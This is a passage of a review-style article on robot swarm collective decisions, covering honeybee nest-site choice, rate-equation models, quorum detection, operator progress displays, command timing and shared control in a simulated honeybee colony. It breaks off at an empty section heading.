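# Showing human operators how far a robot swarm has progressed towards a collective decision

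## How a robot colony reaches a decision and what an operator can see of it

A robot swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots that coordinate through local contact, with no leader. Some swarms have to choose, for instance, which of several places to move to or which target to examine. Support for the options spreads from robot to robot, and the group acts once one option has enough support. A human operator may know things that the robots cannot sense, such as a danger near one of the sites, and may want to influence the choice before it becomes final. To do so, the operator has to see how close the swarm is to a decision. Research on this problem deals mostly with hub-based colonies, which are modelled on bees or ants. The robots in these colonies explore outside a central hub and exchange information only inside it. The best-known natural model for them is a honeybee swarm looking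 for a home.

### How honeybees choose a nest

In late spring a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and this swarm hangs in a cluster from a branch while several hundred scouts search for a cavity to live in. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how the scouts choose one. A scout that finds a usable cavity flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, a repeated run whose angle encodes the site's direction and whose duration encodes its distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site themselves, and dance for it too if they find it good enough.

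Scouts dance longer for better sites. A scout back from a first-rate cavity tends to perform 100 or more dance circuits, and one back from a mediocre cavity only a dozen or so. Each scout then cuts her dance by about 15 circuits per return trip, which widens the difference. A bee that starts at 90 circuits makes 315 in total, while one that starts at 30 makes 45, so a threefold difference on the first trip becomes sevenfold overall. No bee has to compare the sites for this to work. Most bees never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* (2020).

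Scouts also work against rival sites. A scout that has visited one site may butt her head against a bee dancing for another and give a short vibration, called the stop signal. A single signal rarely has a visible effect, but the dancer becomes more likely to quit as signals accumulate. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities, offered each a pair of identical nest boxes, and marked the visitors to each box with a different colour of paint. Before the swarms chose, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. This process, in which supporters of one option make supporters of a rival uncommitted again, is called cross-inhibition. After the choice, the bias disappeared, and dancers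 received 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts in each group. These signals damped dancing in general, which probably helps to bring all the scouts back to the cluster before the swarm leaves.

The contest ends when scouts count enough bees at one nest site. For *Choosing a home* (2003), Seeley and Visscher watched the cluster and both nest boxes at the same time in four swarms. The swarms began preparing for flight when 10 to 15 or more bees were at one box together, whether or not the dancers agreed. This threshold is a quorum, the level of support at which a group's members stop deliberating and begin to act. Since scouts spend most of their time at the cluster, 15 bees at a box means that about 150 are visiting it. In a separate test, Seeley, Visscher and Passino put five good boxes side by side so that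 the scouts spread out among them instead of gathering at one. Four swarms then took an average of 442 minutes to take off, compared with 196 minutes when they had a single box.

After the quorum, scouts return to the cluster and "pipe" by pressing against other bees and vibrating, which prompts those bees to warm their flight muscles by shivering. When the whole swarm has reached about 35°C, the scouts perform the buzz-run, a signal that triggers lift-off (Rangel et al., 2010). The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, during which the remaining disagreement among the dancers tends to disappear. If it doesn't, the swarm takes off with its dancers still split into two strong groups, fails to fly away, and has to settle again.

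### The same process as a rate equation

Roboticists call a swarm's task of choosing the best of *n* options the best-of-*n* problem. Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017), in *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, give each option a quality, which the robots measure, and a cost, which is the average time a robot needs to get one measurement. For a bee choosing a nest site, a cavity's volume is part of its quality, and its distance is part of its cost. The robots don't have to measure the cost, but it still biases the outcome because a nearby site gains visits and supporters sooner. An operator's help is most likely to be useful when the best option takes longest to reach.

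Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, turned the bees' behaviour into a recipe for programming robots. Each robot either favours one option or is uncommitted, meaning that it favours none and others can still recruit it. Four processes move robots between these conditions. An uncommitted robot may discover an option by itself. It may also meet a supporter of some option, who recruits it. A supporter may abandon its option spontaneously, or meet a supporter of a rival and become uncommitted through cross-inhibition. For a large, well-mixed colony, the share of robots favouring option *i* then changes as follows:

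$$\frac{d\Psi_i}{dt} = \gamma_i \Psi_U - \alpha_i \Psi_i + \rho_i \Psi_i \Psi_U - \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_j \Psi_i \Psi_j, \qquad \Psi_U = 1 - \sum_i \Psi_i$$

Here $\Psi_i$ is the share of the whole colony that supports option *i*, and $\Psi_U$ is the uncommitted share. Robots discover option *i* at rate $\gamma_i$ and abandon it at rate $\alpha_i$. Its supporters recruit at rate $\rho_i$, and supporters of a rival option *j* inhibit others at rate $\sigma_j$. All four rates can depend on the quality of the option, $v_i$. In one of the versions that Reina and colleagues tested, discovery and recruitment rise in proportion to quality, abandonment falls as quality rises, and cross-inhibition is constant. The recruitment and cross-inhibition terms each multiply two shares because both processes require two robots to meet.

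Two options are enough to show why small early leads grow. Suppose that A and B are equally good, so that they have the same four rates. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives the growth of A's lead:

$$\frac{d(\Psi_A - \Psi_B)}{dt} = (\rho \Psi_U - \alpha)(\Psi_A - \Psi_B)$$

Discovery and cross-inhibition drop out because each moves the same number of robots on both sides. The larger the lead, the faster it grows, as long as $\rho\Psi_U$ is larger than $\alpha$, that is, as long as supporters recruit faster than they abandon. With made-up rates of $\gamma = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = \sigma = 1$ per minute, and with 30% of the colony for A, 20% for B and 50% uncommitted, the lead of 10 percentage points is widening by 4 points a minute. Cross-inhibition removes 6% of the colony per minute from each side, which is 20% of A's supporters but 30% of B's.

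Cross-inhibition is needed even though it cancels in the subtraction, because it refills the uncommitted pool. With $\sigma = 0$ and the other rates unchanged, the pool settles at about 9% of the colony, $\rho\Psi_U$ falls just below $\alpha$, and any lead slowly shrinks back to a tie. With $\sigma = 1$, a perfect tie would leave about 36% of the colony uncommitted, and the slightest lead would break it. Similarly, in Seeley and colleagues' model of the bees, a swarm with two equal sites stays deadlocked below a critical rate of stop signalling, and above that rate it settles on one of them at random.

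When the options differ in quality, the rates favour the better one, but the feedback will also spread support for the worse one if it gets ahead early by chance. Reina and colleagues analyse this for a version without abandonment. Full support for the better option A is always stable. Full support for the worse option B is also stable if $\gamma_A < \gamma_B + \rho_B$, and a colony that reaches it will not leave by itself. They therefore chose rates that make full support for B unstable whenever the two qualities differ by more than 15%. In simulation, colonies facing such a gap chose correctly at least 90% of the time at every size tested except the smallest, 10 robots, where chance fluctuations were too strong.

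### Speed against accuracy

A colony that waits for more evidence makes better decisions but takes longer. The simplest way to set this balance is to adjust the quorum size. In the computer model of Seeley, Visscher and Passino, a low quorum gave fast but often wrong decisions, a high quorum gave slower but better ones, and a quorum of 15 to 20 bees, close to what real swarms use, was a good compromise. How quickly scouts lose interest also matters. If their dances shorten too quickly, no site reaches a quorum for a long time, but if they shorten too slowly, several sites reach one and the swarm splits.

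The rule robots follow when they disagree also shifts the balance. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) used mathematical models, simulations, and 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots, small laboratory robots about 3 cm across, to compare cross-inhibition with a simpler rule, direct switching, under which a robot copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Direct switching was usually more accurate when nothing distorted the flow of opinions, but mild distortions, such as a few robots that never change their opinion, often left the swarm deadlocked. Cross-inhibition was faster and produced a clear majority under a much wider range of conditions, but early fluctuations sometimes led to a majority for the worse option. This happened less often in larger swarms. Decision time under cross-inhibition hardly changed with swarm size, whereas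 in one of the versions of Reina and colleagues it rose by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in the number of robots.

An operator watching the colony cannot easily tell a good decision from a lucky one, because in both cases support for one option grows faster and faster while support for the others collapses. A steep rise in support is therefore evidence that the colony is about to decide, but only weak evidence that its choice is right.

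### From a majority to a decision

Valentini and colleagues count a collective decision as made when a large majority of the robots, at a threshold set by the designer, favour the same option. That is enough for a simulation that ends there, but the robots in a colony that has to move to a new site must also detect the majority and change what they do. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) calls these implicit and explicit decisions. In an implicit decision, most robots share an opinion but go on behaving as before, whereas an explicit decision switches the colony from debating to acting.

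No robot can see the whole colony, so each has to estimate whether there is a quorum from the opinions it happens to receive. Parker (2009), in *Collective Decision-Making in Decentralized Multiple-Robot Systems*, built a framework with three phases (search, deliberation and commitment) and examined how such estimates go wrong. A robot that samples few opinions may wrongly detect a quorum, and because one robot's estimate can start the commitment phase, a single error may start it too early. Larger samples make errors rarer but take longer to collect.

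The simulated colonies of Cody and colleagues use a strict test. A robot detects a quorum when 15 messages in a row have come from robots in its own state that support its own option. If four out of five messages match and they arrive at random, a given run of 15 succeeds about 3.5% of the time, and if nine out of ten match, about 21%. With a colony evenly split the chance is about 1 in 33,000. The robots apply the test several times on the way from opinion to action:

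| Stage | What the robot does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | Explores, or waits at the hub for a recruiter | Discovery or recruitment |
| Favouring | Revisits its option, then recruits and inhibits at the hub | A detected quorum, or contact with a committed robot |
| Committed | Stays at the hub and commits the robots it meets | Another detected quorum, or contact with a robot already starting to act |
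| Executing | Moves to the chosen site, which becomes the new hub | A last quorum among robots that have arrived, after which all are uncommitted again |

A short starting phase separates commitment from movement, and the table counts it as part of execution. The important change comes at the second quorum test. Until then, favouring robots compete with their rivals and can lose supporters to them. Committed robots convert any that are still deliberating, so the colony now moves only towards commitment.

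The robots in a colony do not all decide at the same moment. Ebert, Gauci and Nagpal (2018), in *Multi-Feature Collective Decision Making in Robot Swarms*, had Kilobots judge whether a projected pattern was mostly black or mostly white. A robot decided irreversibly once its running average of the opinions it heard had stayed beyond 90% agreement for 30 seconds. It then broadcast its decision, which pushed the others the same way. In five trials with physical robots, the first robot decided after about 11 minutes on average and the last after about 40. For the nearly half an hour in between, only some of the robots had decided, so a single "decided" light would have misled an operator whenever it came on.

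Lock-in is the point after which the operator's available commands can no longer change the choice. It depends on what those commands are, so it need not coincide with any of these stages. An operator who can only send more robots to explore loses control early, when few uncommitted robots remain, while one who can order committed robots to stand down keeps control for longer. Bees can also back out after reaching a quorum. One swarm that Seeley and Visscher observed started piping three times in an afternoon and stopped each time, once when the scouts left both boxes and twice when storm clouds came over.

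### What a progress display could show

Each quantity in the rate equation, together with the stage, is a candidate for the screen:

- Support for each option, $\Psi_i$. This is the obvious one, and it shows who is ahead.
- The rate at which that support is changing. An option at 25% and rising fast may be closer to a quorum than one that has sat at 35% for some time.
- The size of the uncommitted pool, $\Psi_U$. It governs whether a lead grows or shrinks, and it is the stock of robots that an operator can steer without first undoing an opinion.
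- The stage, preferably as the number of robots in each one, given how far apart individual decisions can fall.
- The estimated quality of each option, $v_i$. Without it the operator can see that the colony is converging but has no grounds for thinking the choice a mistake.

Assuming a radio link to every robot is risky outdoors, so Cody and colleagues let the operator communicate only with the hub. An option appears on the operator's screen only after a robot has found it, returned to the hub and reported it, so reports from distant sites are older than reports from close ones. In their simulation, drones travel at 60 km/h to sites 150 to 350 metres away, and the flight back takes between 9 and 21 seconds. The simulated robots of Reina and colleagues move at a centimetre per second, and the trip back from a target takes between two and a half and nearly six minutes.

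The information available at the hub is also incomplete. Reina and colleagues set their robots to spend a tenth of their time at the hub on average, so about 50 robots out of 500 are within reach at once. If the colony is exactly tied, a random sample of 50 will often show a split of about 57% to 43%. The sample may not be random, either. In one of the two colony algorithms that Cody and colleagues compare, robots with a longer round trip return less often, so a count at the hub understates support for distant sites. A display can compensate by counting the last report from every absent robot, but some of those reports will be out of date, and a robot that has crashed will still be counted as a supporter.

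Early quality estimates are unreliable because few robots have contributed to them. The sites in the drone simulation have values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, and each robot measures them with an error of 10%. With only one or two reports, the second-best site can easily appear to be the best. The values on the operator's screen did fluctuate at first.

The bees show what an observer at the hub can miss. On that stormy afternoon, the first two bouts of piping began while the dancers at the cluster were almost evenly divided between the boxes. An observer counting dances would have reported a tie, although the scouts had already found their quorum 250 metres away. Robots that test for a quorum at the hub mostly avoid this problem, because they detect it where the operator can, in principle, see it happen.

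### Measuring what the operator has understood

An accurate display can still confuse its user, so researchers measure situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on. They commonly use three levels defined by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving what is happening (level 1), comprehending what it means (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3). During the task, an experimenter asks the operator short probe questions and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. Cody and colleagues, whose operators each watched four colonies, asked about one question a minute. "Which collective is investigating Target 1?" tests level 1. "Which target is the best choice for Collective III?" tests level 2, because the operator has to consider both the quality of the targets and which ones that colony can reach. "Which collective will make the next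 decision?" tests level 3.

Unlike probes, questionnaires ask operators afterwards how well they thought they understood the situation. A common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, takes the operator's rated understanding, subtracts the demands on attention and adds the attention that was available. Operators can feel well informed and be wrong, so their questionnaire and probe scores may disagree. Probes also have weaknesses. With four colonies on the screen, a guess at the level 3 question is right a quarter of the time, and each condition of the experiment included only three questions at that level. Projection also has a limit that no display can remove. When two options are equally good and have equal support, chance decides which one the colony takes, so even an operator who understands the situation perfectly cannot predict the winner.

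## Commands that come too early: experiments on switching a swarm between stable behaviours

An operator who can see how far a swarm has progressed still has to decide when to give a command. The main ideas about timing came from research published between about 2012 and 2015 on simulated swarms that flocked, circled or arranged themselves into shapes. These swarms never chose among options, so the conclusions hold for a hub-based colony only where the two kinds of swarm work alike.

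### Two views of leaving robots alone

An operator managing several independent robots has a reason to hurry, because each robot works for a while, then gets stuck or runs out of instructions, and performs worse until somebody attends to it. Neglect tolerance is the time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops, and it limits how many robots one person can manage. If a robot works unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can serve four others in the meantime, for a maximum of five robots. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, treats this number, the fan-out, as an upper bound that practical problems will lower.

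The robots in a swarm depend on one another, and a new command can disturb an agreement they are still reaching. Some swarms therefore perform better if the operator waits before giving a command, a property called neglect benevolence. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, looked for it in an experiment with 21 people. Each participant steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square in search of 40 coloured targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so participants benefited from keeping the swarm together.

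The robots needed time to agree on a direction after each heading command. When the operator broadcast a new heading, each robot received it with a random error of tens of degrees and set off in its own direction. Every two seconds, it averaged its heading with those of its neighbours within 4 metres, until each connected group was moving the same way. The next command introduced new errors. If it came before the robots had agreed, they could drift apart and lose contact with some neighbours, which slowed the following round of averaging and sometimes split the swarm into disconnected groups.

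Every participant searched under three conditions: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction between operator and swarm, and with the same delay plus a display of each robot's predicted position. Connectivity in the table is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the robots become better linked.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
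| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what their last command had done, so the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues count this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The result supports the claim about cohesion, but people who waited did not find more targets, and without the predictive display they found fewer. The delay also forced them to steer by old information, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of waiting from the harm from the delay.

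Participants also had a command that made the robots move closer together and space themselves evenly. Those who used it after most heading changes covered more ground but steered less accurately, and they found about as many targets as those who seldom used it. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, later summarised the experiment as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, which is a stronger claim than the target counts support.

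### Why an early command can cost time

Two years later, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defined the property mathematically, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to issue a command. According to co-author Sycara, the proof covers every stable linear time-invariant system, meaning one that settles by itself under linear rules that do not change over time.

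The definition starts from a swarm's dynamics, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, and a single command that sends the swarm to a new goal. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state produces a worse result than waiting. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. The theorem therefore guarantees only that waiting sometimes helps, not that it usually does or that a given operator's swarm is in such a state.

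A made-up example with one robot on a line is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that the robot's speed is proportional to its distance from its goal, with a rate $\lambda$ of 0.1 per second. It starts at 0 and is heading for a point 10 metres away when the operator learns that it should go to the 5-metre mark instead. If the command comes at time $T$, when the robot is at $x(T)$, the total time until it is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the new goal $g'$ is

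$$t_{\text{total}} = T + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{|x(T)-g'|}{\varepsilon}$$

as long as the robot is not already that close when the command arrives. With $\varepsilon$ set to 5 centimetres, the timing of the command has a large effect:

| Command given after | Distance left to the new goal | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 m | 46 s |
| 3 s | 2.4 m | 42 s |
| 6 s | 0.5 m | 29 s |
| 7 s | under 5 cm | 7 s |
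| 8 s | 0.5 m | 31 s |
| 20 s | 3.6 m | 63 s |

If the operator issues the new command immediately, the robot slows down because its goal is now only 5 metres away. Under the old command it would have covered those 5 metres much faster, since its goal was twice as far away. Waiting helps as long as the old command moves the robot towards the new goal faster than the new command would. Once the robot has passed the new goal, each further second of waiting worsens the result, and an operator who waits 20 seconds does worse than one who acts immediately.

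A swarm changing formation has many such distances, one for each pattern in which the robots can deviate from the intended shape, and each pattern fades at its own rate. The swarm rarely passes exactly through the new formation while moving towards the previously commanded one, so the gain is usually smaller than in the example. The best moment tends to come when the slowly fading patterns are nearly right for the new shape. In one of Sycara's demonstrations, in which robots arranged themselves in a room, the best moment came after 20.6 seconds, and a command after 10 seconds was too early. The swarm could meet some deadlines only if the command was delayed.

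In the target search, the operator waited for the robots to finish agreeing, but in the formation task the best moment for a new command can come while the swarm is still moving towards the old shape. Sycara also shows a more drastic case, in which an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while after a delay all of them did. Waiting for the swarm to settle is a reasonable rule when new commands break it up, but a poor one when the swarm will drift past the place where the operator wants it.

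### How well people judge the moment

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, tested whether people can themselves find the best moment to give a command. Participants watched a simulated swarm evolve towards one formation and had to divert it to another. The experimenters compared the timing of each person's command with the computed optimum.

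The right moment for a command is hard to see on a plain map of robots. People recognise a group mainly by its members moving together, like birds in a flock, and Sycara points out that robots changing formation offer few such cues. The experimenters therefore also tried displays that showed the consensus variables, the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree. In this kind of formation control, each robot typically has a fixed offset from a common centre, and its consensus variable is its position minus that offset. The display shows these values as a cloud of dots that shrinks to a single point as the robots complete the formation.

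The participants learned to approximate the optimal timing, and displays of consensus variables could improve their performance, but they still tended to give commands too early. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group, notes that the commands in the 2015 experiment almost always came before the optimal time.

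Software could compute when to give a command, as Nagavalli and colleagues proposed in 2014. Li and colleagues tried something similar. Their 21 participants guided ten simulated robots past obstacles by writing a sequence of behaviours, such as "flock north" or "gather", with a duration for each. Eleven of them could choose to enter only the durations and let an algorithm find the best matching behaviours, but they used this aid for only a quarter of their sequences. The two groups completed a similar share of the maps, 74% with the aid available and 77% without it, and their path lengths did not differ significantly. Participants needed fewer attempts in trials where they used the aid, and frequent users found shorter paths, although they may have been more skilful. The algorithm took up to 8 seconds to answer, and participants found it awkward to supply durations before seeing what the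 robots would do. Because participants still had to choose the durations, the experiment does not show whether they would follow a simple signal to wait or act.

The timing of interventions is still an open problem. *HECTOR* (2026), which presents a system for supervising robot fleets, describes deciding when and how operators should step in as a central bottleneck. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gives examples of the rules people invent when supervising a single exploring robot. Novices reacted to plain signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped. One participant gave the robot a certain amount of time to recover before taking over, and an experienced one stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, although it was still moving. These rules all suit neglect tolerance, where falling performance is the signal to act, but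 a swarm halfway to agreement can look just as bad without needing any intervention.

Designers can also reduce how often an operator has to judge when to give a command. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) examines whether a person should continuously steer a robot sheepdog that drives a simulated flock, or give it higher-level commands and leave the execution to it. With higher-level commands, the robot's software times the individual moves. For swarms that the operator commands directly, the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests using three measures to estimate the current benefit of waiting: the time since the last intervention, the accuracy of the swarm's direction and its cohesion. A display could show all three, but the last two apply only to swarms that travel together.

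### Pushing a swarm from one stable behaviour to another

Timing matters less if the swarm can hold a behaviour without further commands. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014), in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, proposed that operators should work with such behaviours instead of individual robots. An attractor is a state or pattern of motion that a system returns to by itself after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting points from which the system settles into it. To change the swarm's behaviour, an operator only has to push it into another basin and can then stop sending commands.

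The simulated swarm had 100 robots that moved at constant speed, like fixed-wing drones. Each one steered away from robots that were too close, aligned itself with others inside a certain radius, and moved towards any robot it could sense. These rules produced two group behaviours. In a flock, all robots travel in the same direction, and in a torus, they circle a common centre that hardly moves. A swarm could loiter over a target as a torus, become a flock to travel, and turn back into a torus at the next target.

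The swarm's behaviour depended on its history, an effect called hysteresis. Brown and colleagues slowly widened the radius within which the robots aligned, and a torus turned into a flock. When they narrowed it again, the flock stayed a flock until the radius reached zero, and even then it broke up into robots circling in both directions instead of returning to a torus. Hysteresis makes a switch hard to undo, because restoring the old settings does not restore the old behaviour. Both behaviours were stable at radii from about 4 to 12 units. At a radius of 8, swarms that started from random positions became a flock about as often as a torus, so Brown and colleagues used this value for the rest of their tests.

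They then tried to switch the swarm's behaviour without changing its settings, using robots called stakeholders. A stakeholder steers towards a weighted mix, $\rho\hat{q} + (1-\rho)u$, where $\hat{q}$ is the direction to a waypoint set by the operator, $u$ is the direction it would take from its neighbours, and $\rho$ is the priority of the operator. The mix could replace either the robot's attraction to its neighbours or its alignment with them. No people took part, and a constant waypoint stood in for an idealised operator. In each run, the swarm had 25 seconds to stabilise and the waypoint then acted for up to 200 seconds. It was removed for the final 50 seconds to test whether the new behaviour would last.

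Lasting switches were possible with enough stakeholders and enough priority for the operator, but switching from flock to torus needed a different kind of influence from switching back. Attraction reliably turned a flock into a torus, except when many stakeholders followed the operator alone ($\rho = 1$). Those swarms often circled the waypoint as a compact flock and never spread into a full ring, so they returned to flocking after release. When the operator tried to turn a torus into a flock, attraction pulled the stakeholders ahead of the others and stretched the group into a long flock, which usually became a torus again when the waypoint disappeared. Influencing alignment instead produced a more compact flock that lasted.

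The swarm's appearance during the command could mislead in both directions. The stretched flock looked like a success but failed on release. When Brown and colleagues used alignment to turn a flock into a torus, stakeholders circled in opposite directions and blocked the ring for as long as the command lasted, but the ring often formed once it ended. They cite this as a case of neglect benevolence. The operator of a progress display therefore needs to see the swarm's current state and some indication of where it would go if the commands stopped. In a colony, this would mean distinguishing support that can sustain itself from support that depends on a continuing command.

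### A quorum that limits the operator's influence

Reaching so many robots is difficult where radio links are poor, and in this design the number of stakeholders required for a switch rose rapidly as the swarm grew. Brown and colleagues therefore added a threshold to the ordinary robots, which receive no commands. An ordinary robot ignored the stakeholders among its neighbours unless it sensed more than $Q$ of them, in which case it aligned with and moved towards stakeholders only. With $Q = 0$, sensing a single stakeholder was enough to trigger this response, and the number of stakeholders required for a reliable switch stayed roughly constant from 100 robots to 400.

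They call this quorum sensing, but unlike the quorum in a colony's decision, it does not measure support for an option or lead to commitment. A robot ignores the stakeholders again as soon as the number it senses falls to $Q$ or below.

If a few robots have strong influence, they can pull the whole swarm with them when they fail or an attacker takes them over. In swarms of 100 robots with up to 50 stakeholders, Brown and colleagues raised the threshold $Q$ from 0 to 6, and the probability of a switch fell as $Q$ rose. A designer could therefore choose before a mission how many robots it should take to change the swarm's behaviour. The evidence on failures is indirect, because it comes from treating the same obedient stakeholders as if they were faulty. They all steered by the same waypoint, which resembles a coordinated attack more than a set of unrelated breakdowns. The threshold also does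 not distinguish between an operator and a fault, so any increase in protection reduces the operator's influence by the same amount.

### Timing when the swarm has to choose

Hysteresis applies most directly to collective choice. Under the rate equation, full support for the worse of two options can be a stable attractor. A colony that has converged on it will stay there even if the operator restores the conditions under which it would have chosen well. Some hysteresis is useful, because without it a colony would keep switching between two good sites. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) deliberately builds it into a proposed controller that switches robots between central planning and swarming according to which costs less. The controller has a separate threshold for each direction, because a single one would make the robots flip back and forth whenever the costs were nearly equal.

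The result on waiting applies less well to colonies. Nagavalli and colleagues' proof concerns linear systems, in which a command eventually moves the swarm to its new goal whatever state the swarm is in, so a late command only delays the swarm's arrival. In a colony, a late command may come after lock-in and fail.

The dynamics before that point also favour acting early. With the made-up rates used earlier for two equally good options, including cross-inhibition, a small lead in a colony close to a tie grows at a rate of about 26% per minute, doubling roughly every 2.7 minutes. To cancel a lead of 2 percentage points, an operator has to move 1% of the colony from one option to the other. After one doubling time the operator has to move 2%, and after two, almost 4%. In this model, an operator who already knows which option is better has no reason to wait.

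When a swarm is choosing between options, the reasons to wait are mostly different. An operator who acts on unreliable early quality estimates may push the colony towards the wrong option, and feedback will then amplify the mistake. Repeated commands can also disrupt the debate, as they disrupted the flock's heading, and some operators of a simulated honeybee colony kept it from converging at all. The best time to intervene is therefore a compromise between learning more about the options and still being able to affect the result. Some commands can still affect it after the swarm has committed to an option but before it carries out the decision.

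The timing of the robots' own updates can also change the result. In the abstract of his doctoral defence, posted by Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli reports shifting the value on which an entire swarm agreed by changing only when some of its robots updated. For example, if two robots hold the values 0 and 10 and both replace their values with the average at the same time, they agree on 5. If the robot holding 10 updates once before the other, its value drops to 5, and the next joint update brings both to 2.5. A command that only pauses some robots can therefore bias this kind of agreement, even though the operator never named a preferred outcome.

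A display that shows little change may also hide a swarm that is about to change. Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, modelled groups in which some members prefer one direction, some prefer another, and the rest have no preference. When the two directions are close together, the group settles on a compromise between them. In a network of two tight clusters with few links between them, the compromise can vanish abruptly once the directions are far enough apart, but the group stays near it for a while before taking a side. Members without a preference lengthen this delay but do not change how far apart the directions must be for the compromise to vanish. During the delay, an operator would see a group that still appeared to agree, although that agreement was no longer stable. A colony cannot move to a point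 halfway between two sites, so the compromise has no counterpart there. The delay might have one, since a colony near a tie also changes slowly at first, and an operator could wrongly conclude that there is time to spare.

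## Beacons and a radial display: guiding a simulated honeybee colony

In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) surveyed earlier work and found only one experiment on how much influence an operator should have over a colony that is choosing a site. It used a simulator from Brigham Young University in which people guide robotic honeybees by placing virtual beacons on a map. A beacon draws some of the robots towards a place, but the robots still make the choice. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) described the simulator and a first design for its display. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) tested a revised version with 36 people.

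### The operator as a single point of failure

A swarm can lose any one of its robots and carry on, because none of them is in charge. Crandall and colleagues argue that an operator with complete control removes this advantage by becoming a single point of failure, whose mistake can ruin the mission. The danger is greatest when the operator has wrong or incomplete information, or has too much to watch at once.

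The proposed remedy is shared control, an idea from driving single robots remotely. For example, a person steers a robot roughly down a corridor, and the robot avoids the obstacles itself. In a colony, the robots would treat the operator's input as one more piece of information and keep deciding by their usual rules.

The hard part is deciding how much weight to give that input. Suppose an operator learns of a coming threat that the robots cannot sense in the area around the hub, and places a beacon outside that area to draw the search there. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and settle on a poor site nearby, even though there is a better one elsewhere in safe territory. If it is too weak, they may pick an excellent site that is still in danger.

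Crandall and colleagues expected a colony to become less tolerant of faults as the operator's influence grew. They sketched three hypothetical curves for this trade-off. In the most favourable one, the operator gains a fair amount of influence before tolerance drops much. In a master's thesis from the same project, *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Ashcraft (2019) proposes a middle range of influence in which the swarm benefits from good input and can still tolerate bad input. There is no unit for influence, so the studies can only rank schemes by how much robot behaviour each lets the operator change.

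### From exploring to piping

The robots follow a model of bees from *Stability of Choice in The Honey Bee Nest-Site Selection Process* (Nevai, Passino and Srinivasan, 2010). All start by exploring in random directions. A robot that finds a site assesses it, flies back to the hub and "dances", which in the simulation means moving around the hub and advertising the site. It dances longer for a better site, as a bee does, and flies out to reassess it more often. Then it rests, as a real robot might to recharge, and observes, wandering around the hub in search of dancers. If it meets one, it leaves to assess the advertised site. If it meets none for long enough, it usually goes exploring again.

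Crandall and colleagues added the final stages of the process. As in real bees, a robot that counts enough others at a site flies back to the hub and starts piping. Pipers advertise their site but no longer reassess it. Once a robot has piped for a set time and senses only other pipers nearby, it moves to the site, which becomes the new hub. This last state is named "commit" in the simulator, although in the terms used so far, piping is the commitment stage and the move is execution. The colony has converged when every robot at the hub is piping. This condition is strict, and robots that keep arriving at the hub for other reasons can delay convergence.

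Without human guidance, the colony often chose well. Crandall and colleagues ran 100 robots through ten environments with obstacles, rough ground and traps, 30 times each. In eight of the environments, an average of 58% to 99.5% of the robots ended up at the best site, and most of the others fell into traps. In the remaining two, only 9% and 3% reached the best site, and about 70% settled for an adequate one. The adequate site was close to the hub, while the best was farther away, near traps and obstacles.

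Ashcraft and colleagues found other conditions that made the choice harder. With 50 robots and 6 sites at equal distances, the colony chose the best site in 65% of runs. With 48 sites, it did so in 39% and took more than 2.5 times as long. In a test with 100 robots and 20 sites, moving the best site farther out reduced its selection by 52%. Placing mediocre sites in front of good ones cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, because an exploring robot turns back at the first site it finds. An operator with a decent map could help in all these cases.

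### What the radial display reveals and hides

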